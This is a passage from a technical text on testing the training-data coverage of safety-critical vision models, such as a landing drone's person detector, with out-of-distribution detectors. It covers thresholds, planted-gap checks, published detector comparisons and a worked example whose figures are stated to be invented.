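A third option is to take features from a separate, general-purpose network. In *FindMeIfYouCan*, Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) used CLIP, a network trained on images paired with text, to measure how closely photo collections resembled a model's training data. Such features reflect content, which brightness and entropy do not, and they do not depend on the model under test. They are a sensible choice for finding what is missing from the data, though CLIP's features may leave out details that matter to a drone,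 such as the few pixels that a person covers from 50 m.

### Reference data

A detector needs examples of familiar images, which for a coverage test are the images the developers trained the model on, after any filtering by the declared domain. If the developers also trained on artificially darkened copies, those belong in the reference data too. Otherwise the detector will flag dark images as unfamiliar even though the training included darkness.

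The detector must be fitted without the test images. Suppose the training data contain no wet grass, but one-fifth of the test images show it. If someone fits a nearest-neighbour detector to both sets, it stores every test image of wet grass, so each one is at distance zero from itself and close to many others like it. The detector flags none of them, and the results don't show the gap in the training data.

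The testers need three sets of images: training images to fit the detector, held-out familiar images to set the threshold, and test images. The training images score too low because the detector and the model have both adapted to them, so a threshold set on those images would flag too many new images of familiar conditions. The testers should split the training and held-out images by site or flight. Dario and colleagues put 22 runways in the training set and five others in the held-out set, which kept near-copies of one picture from appearing in both.

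*Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Pattern Identification* (Xu-Darme, Girard-Satabin and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes detectors that need only familiar data from those that also need examples of unfamiliar data. ODIN needs both. It alters each image slightly and measures how much the softmax probability rises, and its developers choose the size of the alteration by testing on unfamiliar samples. The energy score needs no unfamiliar samples.

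Tuning a detector on unfamiliar samples can produce misleadingly good results. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) examined the common practice of fitting a detector on some images from an unfamiliar data set and scoring it on other images from the same set. Scores rose across a series of detectors, but not when the data set used for scoring was left out of the fitting entirely. The detectors had learned to recognise one particular data set. A drone team that tunes a detector on its photographs of wet grass at one airfield could make the same mistake.

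### Setting the threshold

Testers usually set the threshold so that a chosen share of the held-out familiar images score beyond it. With 1,000 images and a share of 5 percent, the detector flags the 50 it scores as most unusual. A condition that the training data cover well should then have a flag rate of about 5 percent, and only a much higher rate suggests a gap.

The baseline false-alarm rate is an estimate. With 1,000 independent held-out images, the true rate will usually be between about 3.7 and 6.4 percent. With 100, it could easily be anywhere from 2 to 10 percent.

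A conformal threshold comes with a guarantee. For each new input, the testers count how many of the n held-out scores are at least as unusual as the new one, and compute

p = (1 + count) / (n + 1).

The test flags the input if p is at or below a chosen level α. Suppose three of 99 held-out images have scores at least as unusual as the new image's. Then p is (3 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 0.04, and a test with α = 0.05 flags the image. The smallest possible p with n held-out images is 1/(n + 1), so a 5 percent test needs at least 19 held-out images and a 1 percent test at least 99.

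The guarantee is that the probability of flagging a familiar input is at most α, for any detector and any distribution of scores. It assumes that the new familiar input and the held-out ones are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Consecutive video frames violate this assumption, as do held-out scores computed on the model's training images. The guarantee is also an average over possible held-out sets, so a particular set, especially a small one, can still give a false-alarm rate above α. It limits only false alarms, so a detector that returned random scores would satisfy it without distinguishing unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones.

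A detector can flag the intended share of familiar objects on average but far more or fewer in particular groups. Lee and colleagues set a single threshold, meant to flag 5 percent of familiar objects, for all the objects a network found in driving scenes. When they grouped the objects by size and by whether they touched the edge of the image, the share of familiar objects flagged ranged from 0 to 36.6 percent across groups. When they ranked each object only against others in its own group and corrected for the remaining effect of size, the range narrowed to between 2.6 and 5.8 percent.

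A coverage test should use this correction with care. In the drone's images, a person's size depends mostly on altitude, which is one of the domain's parameters. If the training data include few people seen from 45 m, ranking small figures only against other small figures raises the threshold for the underrepresented images and makes the gap harder to see. Testers can run the test with both the corrected and the single threshold. If the high-altitude cells stand out only with the single threshold, size explains the flags, and testers can count the training images from that altitude to check whether any are missing.

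Another approach is to choose the threshold that best separates the model's right answers from its wrong ones. Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, studied which data to use for this. They tested every combination of three sets of small images, two networks and four detectors against nine threats (three sets of unfamiliar objects, three kinds of image degradation and three adversarial attacks), for a total of 216 cases. In each case they set the threshold on four mixtures of data and measured the result on separate images.

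| Data used to set the threshold | Result |
|---|---|
| Familiar images and the threat to be faced | Best overall |
| Familiar images, that threat and the eight others | Worse than with that threat alone |
| Familiar images and the eight other threats | No different from the row above |
| Familiar images only | Best choice if the threat is unknown, using g-mean |

The g-mean is √(recall × specificity), where recall is the share of wrong answers that the detector flags and specificity is the share of right answers that it accepts. A threshold that flags 60 percent of wrong answers and accepts 90 percent of right ones has a g-mean of 0.73, and one that flags everything has a g-mean of 0. The more common F1 score does not fall to 0 when a threshold flags everything. In early experiments, thresholds chosen by F1 flagged every image in 116 of 864 cases, and the team had to rebalance the data before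 using F1.

Surprisingly, adding more kinds of threat did not help. Dang and colleagues suggest that a broad mixture spreads out the scores of both right and wrong answers, so the best threshold for the mixture does not suit any single threat. They also point out that developers who already had examples of a threat would normally add them to the training data.

The study's thresholds are meant to reject individual wrong answers, and setting them requires labelled errors, which may be scarce for a good model. A coverage test compares groups of images, so a fixed 5 percent false alarm rate is more useful because testers then know to expect a flag rate of about 5 percent in a well-covered cell. Testers should settle on a rule before looking at the test images. If they use two detectors at 5 percent each, the pair may flag up to 10 percent of familiar images, so they should report the two flag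 rates separately.

### Whether any family wins

No family of detectors is best in every case. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50 image classifiers, trained in different ways on the same photographs. The type of unfamiliar image accounted for 34 percent of the variation in AUROC, and the pairing of model and detector for another 21 percent. The pairing mattered far more than the choice of detector or model alone.

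SCALE, which rescales a network's internal activations before computing the energy, had the best average rank, 5.15 out of 21, but its results depended heavily on how the model had been trained. GRAM, which compares statistics of the features at several layers, averaged 6.54, and its results varied less. For models trained with modern techniques such as blending pairs of images, Krumpl and colleagues recommend detectors that use distances or feature statistics, including nearest neighbours. Once a model's accuracy exceeded that of the standard ResNet-50, about 76 percent, detection became slightly worse on average.

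In one of their comparisons, the softmax detector had an AUROC of 90.7 percent at separating unfamiliar images from familiar ones that the model classified correctly, but only 67.7 percent when the model had misclassified the familiar images. The nearest-neighbour detector had AUROCs of 89.1 and 84.0 percent on the same two tasks. Many of the images that the softmax detector flags are therefore familiar ones that the model misclassified, and a coverage test needs to distinguish these from missing data.

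Distance detectors also did well in a harder test. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on 655 photographs that people had wrongly assigned to one of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a standard image collection. Variants of the Mahalanobis distance were best for six of the eight classifiers tested. But with the threshold set to accept 95 percent of familiar photographs, even the best pairing of classifier and detector accepted 64.4 percent of the wrongly assigned ones as familiar. With the most accurate classifier, Mahalanobis variants came first on eight of 15 sets of unfamiliar images, and five other methods shared the remaining seven.

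The team also tried networks that match images to text, which can compare an image with the names of the known classes and with a list of names for things outside them. The networks accepted 58.6 percent of the unfamiliar photographs on average when a language model had written the list, but only 13.8 percent when the list gave the correct names. Like a list of domain parameters, this approach works well only for things that somebody thought to name.

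Detectors can perform much worse outside photography. *MOOD* (2026) tested them in 264 settings on models that predict the properties of materials. Every detector that learned without labelled examples of unfamiliar data had a median AUROC within one percentage point of the 50 percent expected from guessing. Distance methods were again the strongest family, but choosing the best one in each setting still gave an average AUROC of only 55.3 percent.

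*SABRE* (2026), which proposes a method for selecting detectors on a limited budget, notes that people often assume a detector's benchmark performance will carry over to deployment. These comparisons give little support to that assumption, and most of them test for new kinds of object, whereas a coverage test mostly looks for known objects in new conditions, such as people on wet grass. Testers can use a benchmark to draw up a shortlist, perhaps nearest neighbours and a Mahalanobis variant alongside the image properties, but they then have to check the shortlisted detectors on their own model and data.

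### Models that draw boxes

Most of these detectors were designed for classifiers, which give one answer per image. The drone's network and the runway network are object detectors, which draw a box around each object they find and attach a class and a confidence score to it. We call such a network a "box model" here to avoid confusion with out-of-distribution detectors. An out-of-distribution detector for a box model usually scores each box separately.

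An out-of-distribution detector that works for one object-detection model can fail for another. Lee and colleagues ran several detectors on two object-detection models with the same architecture, one trained on everyday photographs (PASCAL VOC) and the other on driving scenes (BDD100K). The unfamiliar objects came from a third dataset, COCO. The last row shows their own method, which measures the Mahalanobis distance at the end of the backbone and ranks each box against others of similar size.

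| Detector | AUROC, everyday photographs | AUROC, driving scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 83.2 | 75.9 |
| Energy | 83.6 | 77.5 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 58.0 | 88.1 |
| Nearest neighbours | 84.7 | 90.1 |
| Lee and colleagues' method | 91.5 | 95.1 |

The ordinary Mahalanobis distance was barely better than guessing on one model and much better than softmax on the other. The nearest-neighbour method was the best of the four standard methods on both models.

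The model's architecture can also restrict the choice of detector. Montoya and colleagues could use only output-based scores with YOLOv8, a popular, fast object-detection model, because it has no final list of features for each box. Lee and colleagues get features for each box by averaging the part of the backbone's feature map that lies inside it. This might also work for YOLO models, but they tested it only on two other architectures.

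A more serious problem is that a detector can score only the boxes that the model draws. Montoya and colleagues found that in one widely used test, 59 percent of the images of unfamiliar objects had no boxes at all, so these images did not count towards the published scores. The methods found about 14 percent of the unfamiliar objects that resembled the known classes. Of the least similar objects, output-based methods found about 3 percent and feature-based methods about 9 percent.

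The drone's most dangerous error is missing a person, and a missed person has no box to score. Most pictures of a landing site will also contain no people, so a detector that scores boxes would give no score for most of the test images, however strange the ground looks. The testers therefore need a score for the whole image, computed from its pixel properties or from features averaged across it.

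Testers could also borrow a check from Lee and colleagues, who placed boxes at random on empty background to see whether their method was reacting to the scene instead of the object. For one pair of data sets it was, with an AUROC of 73.5 percent, where 50 would have meant no reaction. Reacting to the scene is a flaw in a method for recognising unknown objects, but in a coverage test the scene is part of the condition. Boxes on empty ground would let testers score wet grass even when nobody is standing on it.

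## Checking the detector before relying on it

Suppose a detector flags 5 percent of the drone's photographs of wet grass, the same share it flags among familiar images. The training data may cover wet grass well, or the detector may be unable to tell wet grass from dry, in which case it would flag 5 percent even if the training data contained no wet grass.

The absence of an alarm is stronger evidence of coverage when the detector flags more of the real gaps. Suppose the testers think the training data are equally likely to include or lack wet grass, and the detector raises a false alarm for 5 percent of the conditions that the data cover. If it flags 90 percent of missing conditions, the absence of an alarm lowers the chance of a gap from 50 to about 10 percent. If it flags 20 percent, the chance falls only to about 46 percent.

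Some detectors are very poor at distinguishing out-of-distribution inputs from familiar ones. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network to classify photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks with 95 percent accuracy on new images, then tested it on photographs of dogs. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of 53.7 percent, barely better than guessing. The network gave dogs almost the same features as cats because its training had not required it to tell them apart.

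### How to plant a gap

Testers can find out what a detector notices by creating a gap on purpose:

1. Choose a condition that the training data cover well, such as wet grass.
2. Remove every image of it from the training data and from the held-out images that set the threshold, including altered copies and neighbouring video frames.
3. Retrain the model with the same settings, then fit the detector and its threshold again.
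4. Run the new detector on the removed images and on familiar images that it has not seen, and compare the flag rates.
5. Measure the retrained model's error rate on the removed images.
6. Put the images back and repeat with other conditions, including some that are hard to see and some combinations of conditions.

The held-out condition has to be removed completely from the training data. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a public test in which the supposedly unknown images included a class from the training data. AUROC was 32.6 percent, and it rose to 91.1 percent after that class was removed. A drone team could make the same mistake by deleting the photographs labelled "wet grass" but keeping those labelled "grass, after rain".

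Testers need to retrain both the model and the detector without the wet grass images, because a model that has learned wet grass keeps features for it. Krumpl and colleagues found that a detector's performance depends heavily on how developers trained the model, so testers should repeat the check after any major change to the training. Many developers start from a network that someone else has trained on general photographs, as Dario and colleagues did for their runway detector. Those photographs may include plenty of wet grass, which the testers cannot remove. They can still use the network for the check, because a model with a real gap in the developers' own data would start from the same network.

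Step 5 shows whether a gap the detector missed matters. If the retrained model still finds people on wet grass, it did not need those examples, and the detector's failure to flag the gap does no harm. The dangerous result is a high error rate on wet grass while the detector flags no more inputs than usual.

The detector can work for a coverage test even if it flags well under 100 percent of the removed images, because the test uses groups of images. Suppose testers suspect a gap whenever the detector flags at least 10 of 100 independent images. If a condition is well covered and has a true flag rate of 5 percent, they will wrongly suspect a gap about 3 percent of the time. If a condition is missing and has a flag rate of 20 percent, they will detect the gap more than 99 percent of the time, although the detector would be nearly useless for judging single images. At a flag rate of 10 percent,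 they will detect the gap only about 55 percent of the time.

Testers also need a control condition that is rare but present in the training data. Zadorozhny, Thoral and colleagues (2021) warn in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Medical Applications* that a detector can wrongly flag members of a small class that belongs to the data. If the detector flags rare and missing conditions equally often, testers should interpret its flags as signs of rarity.

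### Published experiments

The clearest experiments of this kind come from hospitals. *Uncertainty estimation for classification and risk prediction on medical tabular data* (2020) describes the basic design. The researchers left one group of patients out of the training data, then compared the model's uncertainty on that group with its uncertainty on ordinary test patients.

In *Trust Issues*, Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) tested out-of-distribution detectors on two collections of intensive-care records, with 21,139 and 38,072 stays. Their models predicted from the first 48 hours of a stay whether the patient would die in hospital. The researchers left out patients by ethnicity, gender, type of admission or diagnosis, and in one collection they also tested newborns. They compared output-based scores, ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout, an autoencoder and a simpler statistical model of the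 data.

Every method failed on every group except newborns, who differed from the other patients on the largest share of measurements. Most of the models predicted deaths well, with an AUROC of about 84 percent, so good predictions do not guarantee good detection. The team also multiplied one measurement at a time by factors from 10 to 10,000, as a faulty device might. With most methods, the corrupted records scored as more familiar than the originals, and more so as the factor grew. The autoencoder and the statistical model were among the few exceptions.

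A failure like this can mean that the detector is weak or that the group barely differs from the training data. Ulmer and colleagues therefore counted the measurements on which each group differed significantly from the training patients. A drone team could do the same with image properties such as brightness and edges before drawing conclusions from a gap the detector missed.

Zadorozhny and colleagues had more success with records from an Amsterdam hospital and detectors that model the data directly. The best detector, a normalizing flow, is a network that estimates how probable a record is. It separated COVID-19 patients from the familiar ones with an AUROC above 90 percent, while an autoencoder and two other methods exceeded 70 percent. In a test that varied the difficulty, the familiar patients were in their last day of intensive care, and all but one of the detectors gave higher scores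 to patients who were further from leaving. Most of the unfamiliar groups were patients whom the entry criteria had excluded, which probably made them easier to recognise than a group cut from the middle of the data. Where there are too few excluded patients, the team recommends withholding groups from the training data and training a new detector for each.

They also check why a detector flags a group. They split the data on one measurement, such as heart rate, and then check whether it ranks high by Shapley values, which divide a score among the inputs that produced it. The drone's testers need a similar check. If all their wet-grass photographs come from one airfield with a red hangar, the detector may flag the hangar. It would then seem to find the planted gap but would miss wet grass anywhere else.

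Camera experiments are usually less realistic. *Reduced Robust Random Cut Forest for Out-Of-Distribution detection in machine learning models* (2022) trained a driving model and its detector on simulated scenes without rain, then added light, medium or heavy rain. The detector's score rose well above the threshold in all three cases. This is close to what the drone team needs, but simulated rain changes the whole image and may be easier to detect than a patch of wet ground. According to the survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), most studies of changed conditions alter test images artificially, and some use driving simulators. That leaves little evidence about gaps that occur naturally in photographs.

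In his ETH Zurich thesis, *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications*, Valentin (2022) wrote two planted-gap tests as short programs. His example is a camera model that estimates an aircraft's position on a runway. One test removes the training images with the top and bottom 10 percent of values of some quantity, such as sideways offset, and retrains the model. It then finds the range that contains 98 percent of the model's values for the remaining images, and passes the model only if at most 2 percent of the removed images fall inside that range. A failure means that the model represents extreme positions as if they were ordinary, which Valentin calls feature collapse, so no detector that relies on those features could find the gap.

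His other test removes a combination of two features from the training data, such as one offset with one angle, but keeps examples of each feature separately. He repeats this 20 times with different combinations, and the retrained model must keep more than 90 percent of its normal performance each time. This tests the model, not the detector, but it answers the question in step 5 when there are too many parameters to photograph every combination.

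### Conditions that nobody thought to remove

Testers can remove only conditions that are already in the data and that they can name. Suppose they plant five gaps and the detector finds all five. By the calculation used earlier for error rates, they can say with 95 percent confidence only that it would find at least 55 percent of such gaps. That calculation also requires the five to be a random sample of possible gaps, which they are not, because the testers chose them. A condition that nobody has thought of may differ from all five.

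Detectors can also look equally good because the test is too easy. *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers* (2022) reports that at least seven detectors got near-perfect results on a popular test of separating photographs of animals and vehicles from pictures of house numbers, so the test could not show which was better. The paper proposes searching a family of variations, made with image transformations or an image-generating network, for the unfamiliar image that a detector most confidently accepts. A drone team could run such a search over grass height, shadow and camera blur. The search covers more than a few removed conditions, but someone still has to choose the family of variations.

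In *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018) proposed evaluating detectors with three data sets instead of two, so that a detector's final score comes from unfamiliar data that wasn't used to prepare it. A team that uses planted gaps to choose between detectors should likewise save a few of the gaps for the final check.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

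Even a detector that found every unfamiliar image would miss some of the model's errors. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) measured how many, and they argue that a monitor should look for inputs outside the model scope, whether or not they resemble the training data.

Their brightness example shows why no clear point separates in-distribution from out-of-distribution images. They took a network that classifies small photographs and brightened its test images in steps. Its accuracy fell from 0.937 on the originals to 0.804, 0.552 and 0.379. The network is still mostly right after the first step, and a person may doubt that the objects in the brightest images are still recognisable. The team also cites a result that new images almost never lie geometrically between existing ones. Strictly, only the training images are certain to be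 in-distribution.

A perfect detector's scores depend on where the edge is set. Suppose there are 10,000 original images and 10,000 brightened ones, and the detector flags all the brightened ones and none of the originals. Its recall on the network's errors and its precision, the share of flagged images the network gets wrong, can then be calculated from the network's accuracy on each set.

| Brightness factor | Network's accuracy | Recall on errors | Precision on errors |
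|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.804 | 0.76 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.552 | 0.88 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.379 | 0.91 | 0.62 |

The detector never reaches a recall of 1 because it accepts all 630 of the original images that the network misclassifies. At factor 2, the network correctly classifies four out of five of the images that the detector flags.

Guérin and colleagues made this comparison on a larger scale. They paired each of three collections of small images with nine unfamiliar sets. Three of the nine contained new kinds of object, three contained altered images (brightened, blurred or pixelated), and three contained adversarial attacks. They tested the 27 pairings on two networks, a DenseNet and a ResNet, for a total of 54 cases. They knew which images were unfamiliar, so they could simulate a perfect detector.

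For new kinds of object, the perfect detector's median recall on the network's errors was below 0.93, so it missed more than 7 percent of the errors in at least half of the 18 cases. Its precision was always 1, because a network cannot correctly identify a class that is not among its outputs. For altered images and attacks, recall was even lower, and precision dropped considerably because the network often classified unfamiliar images correctly.

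Recall also depends on the mix of familiar and new images. Suppose the same network, which is wrong on 630 of 10,000 familiar images, is also tested on only 100 images of new objects and gets them all wrong. A perfect detector would flag 100 of the 730 errors, a recall of 14 percent. As the training data cover more of the domain, a larger share of the remaining errors will be on familiar images, where an out-of-distribution detector cannot find them.

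The team then compared six real monitors: the Mahalanobis distance, the largest softmax probability, the energy score, versions of the last two that first clip extreme activations, and Outside-the-Box, which flags anything outside the smallest box that contains the training features. Outside-the-Box clearly had the highest recall on errors, but not on unfamiliar images. The benefit of clipping was also clearest when the team measured how well the monitors caught errors. A benchmark that ranks detectors by how well they recognise unfamiliar images may therefore pick the wrong one for finding errors.

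A ResNet misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, and these often lay far from the others of their class, which stretched the boxes. Fitting Outside-the-Box without them raised its average recall from 0.75 to 0.77, with precision about the same at 0.68. For a coverage test, it makes sense to fit the detector both ways, because leaving these images out better reflects what the model has learned, while keeping them in better reflects what the data contain.

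### Whether detection reveals failed learning

Hodge and colleagues claim that detection can reveal the patches B, where the model's learning failed. The results of Guérin and colleagues count against this claim for detectors in the strict sense, since even a perfect one accepted every familiar image that the model got wrong.

Hodge and colleagues consider a wider set of tools. They distinguish filters, which use the model's own features, from wrappers, which add a separate algorithm around the model, and say that developers can tailor a wrapper to familiar inputs that the model gets wrong. For failures of learning, they list scores based on the model's output, such as the largest softmax probability, the largest logit, energy and entropy. For uncertainty about what the model has learned, they add ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout, which they consider too approximate for most safety-critical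 use during operation but suitable for verification.

Some evidence supports the output-based scores. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) compared how well methods find a classifier's errors across realistic causes of failure, and none of the common methods beat the plain softmax score. The paper recommends computing that score from logits in 64-bit precision, because coarser rounding makes it look worse than it is. The softmax detector also flags familiar images that the classifier gets wrong, which helps when looking for errors but is a nuisance when looking for missing data.

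The softmax score works only if the model has low confidence on the inputs it misclassifies. If annotators labelled one sign as another throughout the training data, the model will misclassify that sign with high confidence, and so will every member of an ensemble.

The networks in an ensemble can also share a failure that labels didn't cause. In Hodge and colleagues' example, the sign was learned badly because of the training settings. Five networks with those settings would probably all learn it badly, and they might agree on the wrong answer. Valentin explains that networks can agree without being right because simple models extend the same straight line far beyond their data, and because an output function that levels off at 1 turns very different internal values into the same answer. He suggests, as a conjecture, varying the design of the networks, for example by combining convolutional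 networks with attention-based ones. This fits the sign example, since networks with different settings are more likely to disagree about the sign.

Some output-based and disagreement-based scores may therefore reveal some of the patches, but a score that flags nothing is not evidence that there are none. Testers can measure how well a score finds them by calculating its AUROC for separating the model's right and wrong answers on labelled images of familiar conditions. The labels already show where the errors are in those images, so the score is most useful for suggesting which unlabelled images to label next.

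### Redefining the term, or flagging anyway

One response to this problem is to redefine "out-of-distribution". Valentin points out that a runway photograph with an eagle in one corner could not have come from a training set without eagles, yet a good model should handle it. He therefore calls an input in-distribution if it has a true answer, if models trained in the same way make similar predictions for it, and if their stated uncertainty is very likely to be accurate. Because the definition refers to many retrained models, one network getting an input right is not enough to make that input in-distribution.

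This matches what developers want to know, and it resolves the problem with the eagle. But in a coverage test, it puts the rare sign and the badly learned sign in the same category, although they need different remedies. Checking whether the uncertainty estimates are accurate also requires labels, so the test loses the advantage of working without them.

Guérin and colleagues mention another definition, under which a set of images is out-of-distribution if the model's accuracy on it falls below a chosen limit. This definition is clear and suits a cell-by-cell test, but it only restates the error rate.

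Dario and colleagues keep the ordinary meaning and defend flagging unfamiliar inputs even where the model happens to be right. They call this a precautionary principle and accept that it will reject many images the model could have handled, arguing that badly degraded images are rare in practice. The case for caution is stronger before release, when a flag takes only some of an engineer's time. If the model is right on 20 out of 20 unfamiliar images, its true error rate there could still be as high as 14 percent. Testers can use the flags to see where they have few examples, then collect and label enough images to estimate the error rate there.

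### Limits in theory

Detectors are trained only on familiar data, which limits how well any of them can perform. Suppose that images differ only in brightness, and that the training images are spread evenly between 0 and 1. In one case, the unfamiliar images are spread evenly over the upper half of that range, and in another, over the lower half. A detector that treats brighter images as more suspicious has an AUROC of 75 percent in the first case and 25 percent in the second. The two figures average exactly 50 percent for any detector, because the two unfamiliar sets, combined in equal parts, have the same distribution as the training data. Collecting more training images cannot help, since they are the same in both cases.

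Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, prove general results about when detection is learnable, meaning that some algorithm, given enough familiar data, comes as close as desired to the best possible performance for every unfamiliar distribution under consideration. No algorithm can do this if familiar and unfamiliar data may overlap, as in the brightness example. Without overlap, detection with ordinary fully connected networks is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet that condition, but there are so many possible images that the result gives no usable number of photographs to collect.

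They also show that detection is learnable for images whose content and style both differ clearly from the training data, and that under certain conditions the theory supports standard methods such as softmax and energy scores. They conclude that nobody should expect "a universally working OOD detection algorithm" and that different situations need different ones. For the drone, the theory therefore offers most support for detecting the gaps that are easiest to see, such as snow when the training data comes from summer, and least for detecting wet grass that looks much like dry grass.

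Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider the existing theory too pessimistic because detection works reasonably well in practice. They distinguish uniform learnability, where one amount of data must suffice for every case, from non-uniform learnability, where the amount may vary by case. Several cases that are impossible under the uniform definition become possible under the non-uniform one. This weakens the claim that detection is hopeless, but it gives testers little basis for approving a detector, because they do not know which case they are in and so cannot tell whether they have enough data.

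### Whether detectors answer the right question

Li and colleagues object to the whole approach. Feature-based detectors test whether an input's features are far from those seen in training, and output-based detectors test whether the model is unsure which label to give. Neither tests whether the input comes from a different distribution, and Li and colleagues argue that no adjustment to the scores can fix this.

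To measure how much error comes from the features, they trained a simple classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, which ordinary detectors cannot do. Even this classifier could not fully separate the harder sets, so some of the error lies in the features. The largest network they tried, trained on internet-scale data, still had more than 5 percent error. The Mahalanobis distance improved by more than 10 percentage points on average when they kept only the most useful directions in the features. But the directions that helped detect one unfamiliar set made detection of others worse, so developers cannot choose them in advance.

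The models were unsure about familiar photographs that showed several known objects, and output-based scores separated these from unfamiliar photographs with an AUROC of only about 60 percent. At thresholds that accepted 95 percent of familiar images, the scores also accepted more than 60 percent of unfamiliar ones on average across 14 models. Ensembles and similar methods estimate the uncertainty that comes from limited data, but these estimates became less useful as the training data grew, because the plausible models increasingly agreed.

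One of their arguments applies directly to coverage. Developers design and train models to give the same answer in different light and weather, so a model's output should not change much when the grass is wet, which makes that output a poor way to detect wet grass. A coverage test should therefore include a detector that works from the image itself or uses a general-purpose network, and not rely on output-based scores to find missing conditions. That will not remove the problem entirely. Li and colleagues found that pre-training on many classes generally helps but leaves a large gap, and that models that fit the training data more closely can be worse at detection.

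*Decodable but Not Detectable* accepts that there is a gap between ordinary detectors and a classifier that has seen both kinds of data, and it reports the same gap on other tests. But the jump from 32.6 to 91.1 percent came from correcting a faulty test, so some of the poor results in this field are due to how people test detectors.

Part of the criticism also does not apply to a coverage test. Li and colleagues mainly examine decisions about single images from unknown classes, whereas testers compare groups of images and need only a clear rise in the flag rate. Testers also have a collection of test images, which a detector in flight lacks. They can train a classifier to tell these from the training images and score it on images it has not seen. If wet grass is equally common in both collections, the classifier will do no better than chance on photographs of it. If the training data contain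 no wet grass, the classifier will confidently assign those photographs to the test collection. This comes close to what Li and colleagues recommend, which is to estimate directly the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. The classifier will also respond to a new camera or an unfamiliar airfield, so the testers still have to look at the photographs it singles out and work out what they have in common.

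## Running the test and reading the result

Once a detector has found planted gaps, the testers can run it on the images they collected for each cell. They first save the model, the fitted detector and the threshold under version numbers and freeze them until the results are complete. Also beforehand, they write down what counts as an error, which groups they will compare and how they will compute intervals. If someone adjusts the threshold after seeing the flags, its false-alarm rate is no longer known. If the developers retrain the model halfway through, the error rates combine results from two different models.

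The run itself has five steps:

1. Pass every test image through the detector and the model once, and store the score, the flag and the model's output with the cell, flight, camera and date.
2. Compare each output with its label and mark the errors. The labellers should not see the model's output, because it is easy to accept a plausible box without checking it.
3. Compute the flag rate and the error rate for each cell.
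4. Compute a 95 percent confidence interval for each rate.
5. Compare each cell's flag rate with the rate on the held-out familiar images.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. The drone's network may miss people in at most 6 percent of images, and every test image shows at least one person. The threshold flags 50 of 1,000 held-out familiar images, or 5 percent. The testers have 400 labelled images for each of four cells.

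| Cell | Flagged | Flag rate (95% interval) | Errors | Error rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete, dry | 22 | 5.5% (3.7 to 8.2) | 12 | 3.0% (1.7 to 5.2) |
| Concrete, rain | 20 | 5.0% (3.3 to 7.6) | 56 | 14.0% (10.9 to 17.7) |
| Grass, dry | 148 | 37.0% (32.4 to 41.8) | 14 | 3.5% (2.1 to 5.8) |
| Grass, rain | 232 | 58.0% (53.1 to 62.7) | 88 | 22.0% (18.2 to 26.3) |
| All four | 422 | 26.4% | 170 | 10.6% |

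These are Wilson intervals. If p is the observed share among n images, and z is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence, the interval extends equally far on both sides of a centre:

centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) / (1 + z²/n).

For concrete in rain, p is 56/400 = 0.14, the centre is 0.143 and the half-width is 0.034. The simpler textbook interval, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), fails for small shares. If the network made no errors on 400 images, that interval would have zero width, wrongly implying that the network never makes an error. The Wilson interval would run from 0 to 0.95 percent.

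The 5 percent flag rate on the held-out images is also an estimate, with an interval from 3.8 to 6.5 percent. The flag rates of the two concrete cells are consistent with this estimate, and those of the two grass cells are far above it.

The totals show that the network fails its requirement, but not where it fails. The detector's flags depend mostly on the surface. It flags 47.5 percent of the grass images and about 5 percent of the concrete ones. The network's errors depend mostly on the weather, with an error rate of 18 percent in rain and about 3 percent in dry conditions. A team with a detector and no labels would investigate the two grass cells and ignore concrete in rain, which accounts for a third of all errors.

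Weighting the cells by their expected share of landings can even bring the overall error rate within the limit. If it rains during 10 percent of landings, and half the landings are on grass in both wet and dry weather, the weighted error rate is 4.7 percent.

The Wilson intervals assume independent images. If the 400 images in a cell come from 40 flights, the testers can resample flights instead. They draw 40 flights at random, allowing repeats, recompute the rate, and do this a thousand times. The middle 95 percent of the results gives the new interval, which will usually be wider than the Wilson interval.

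### Allowing for the number of cells

With 400 images and a true flag rate of 5 percent, a well-covered cell has about a 5 percent chance of reaching 28 flags. If all 216 cells of the full division were well covered, about ten would reach 28 flags by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5 percent false-alarm rate by the number of cells, which raises the threshold to 38 flags. The chance of at least one false alarm in the whole test is then about 3 percent.

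The higher threshold doesn't change the result for the grass cells, but it makes subtle gaps harder to find. A cell with a true flag rate of 8 percent would reach the lower threshold of 28 flags about four times in five, but the higher threshold of 38 only about one time in six. Since checking a cell unnecessarily takes little effort, testers can use the lower threshold to decide where to look and the higher one to decide what to report as an established difference.

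The number of cells also matters when testers claim that a cell meets its requirement. They need no correction if they claim only that every cell meets it, because they would make that claim wrongly only if a bad cell passed its own check. In the example, however, two cells have failed, and the testers want to claim that the other two, which they chose after seeing the results, meet the requirement. To allow for four cells, they should use 98.75 percent intervals (z = 2.50). This raises the upper limit for dry concrete from 5.2 to just under 6.0 percent and the limit for dry grass from 5.8 to 6.6 percent. Dry grass still looks accurate, but the testers need more labelled images before they can claim that it meets the requirement.

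### What the two rates mean together

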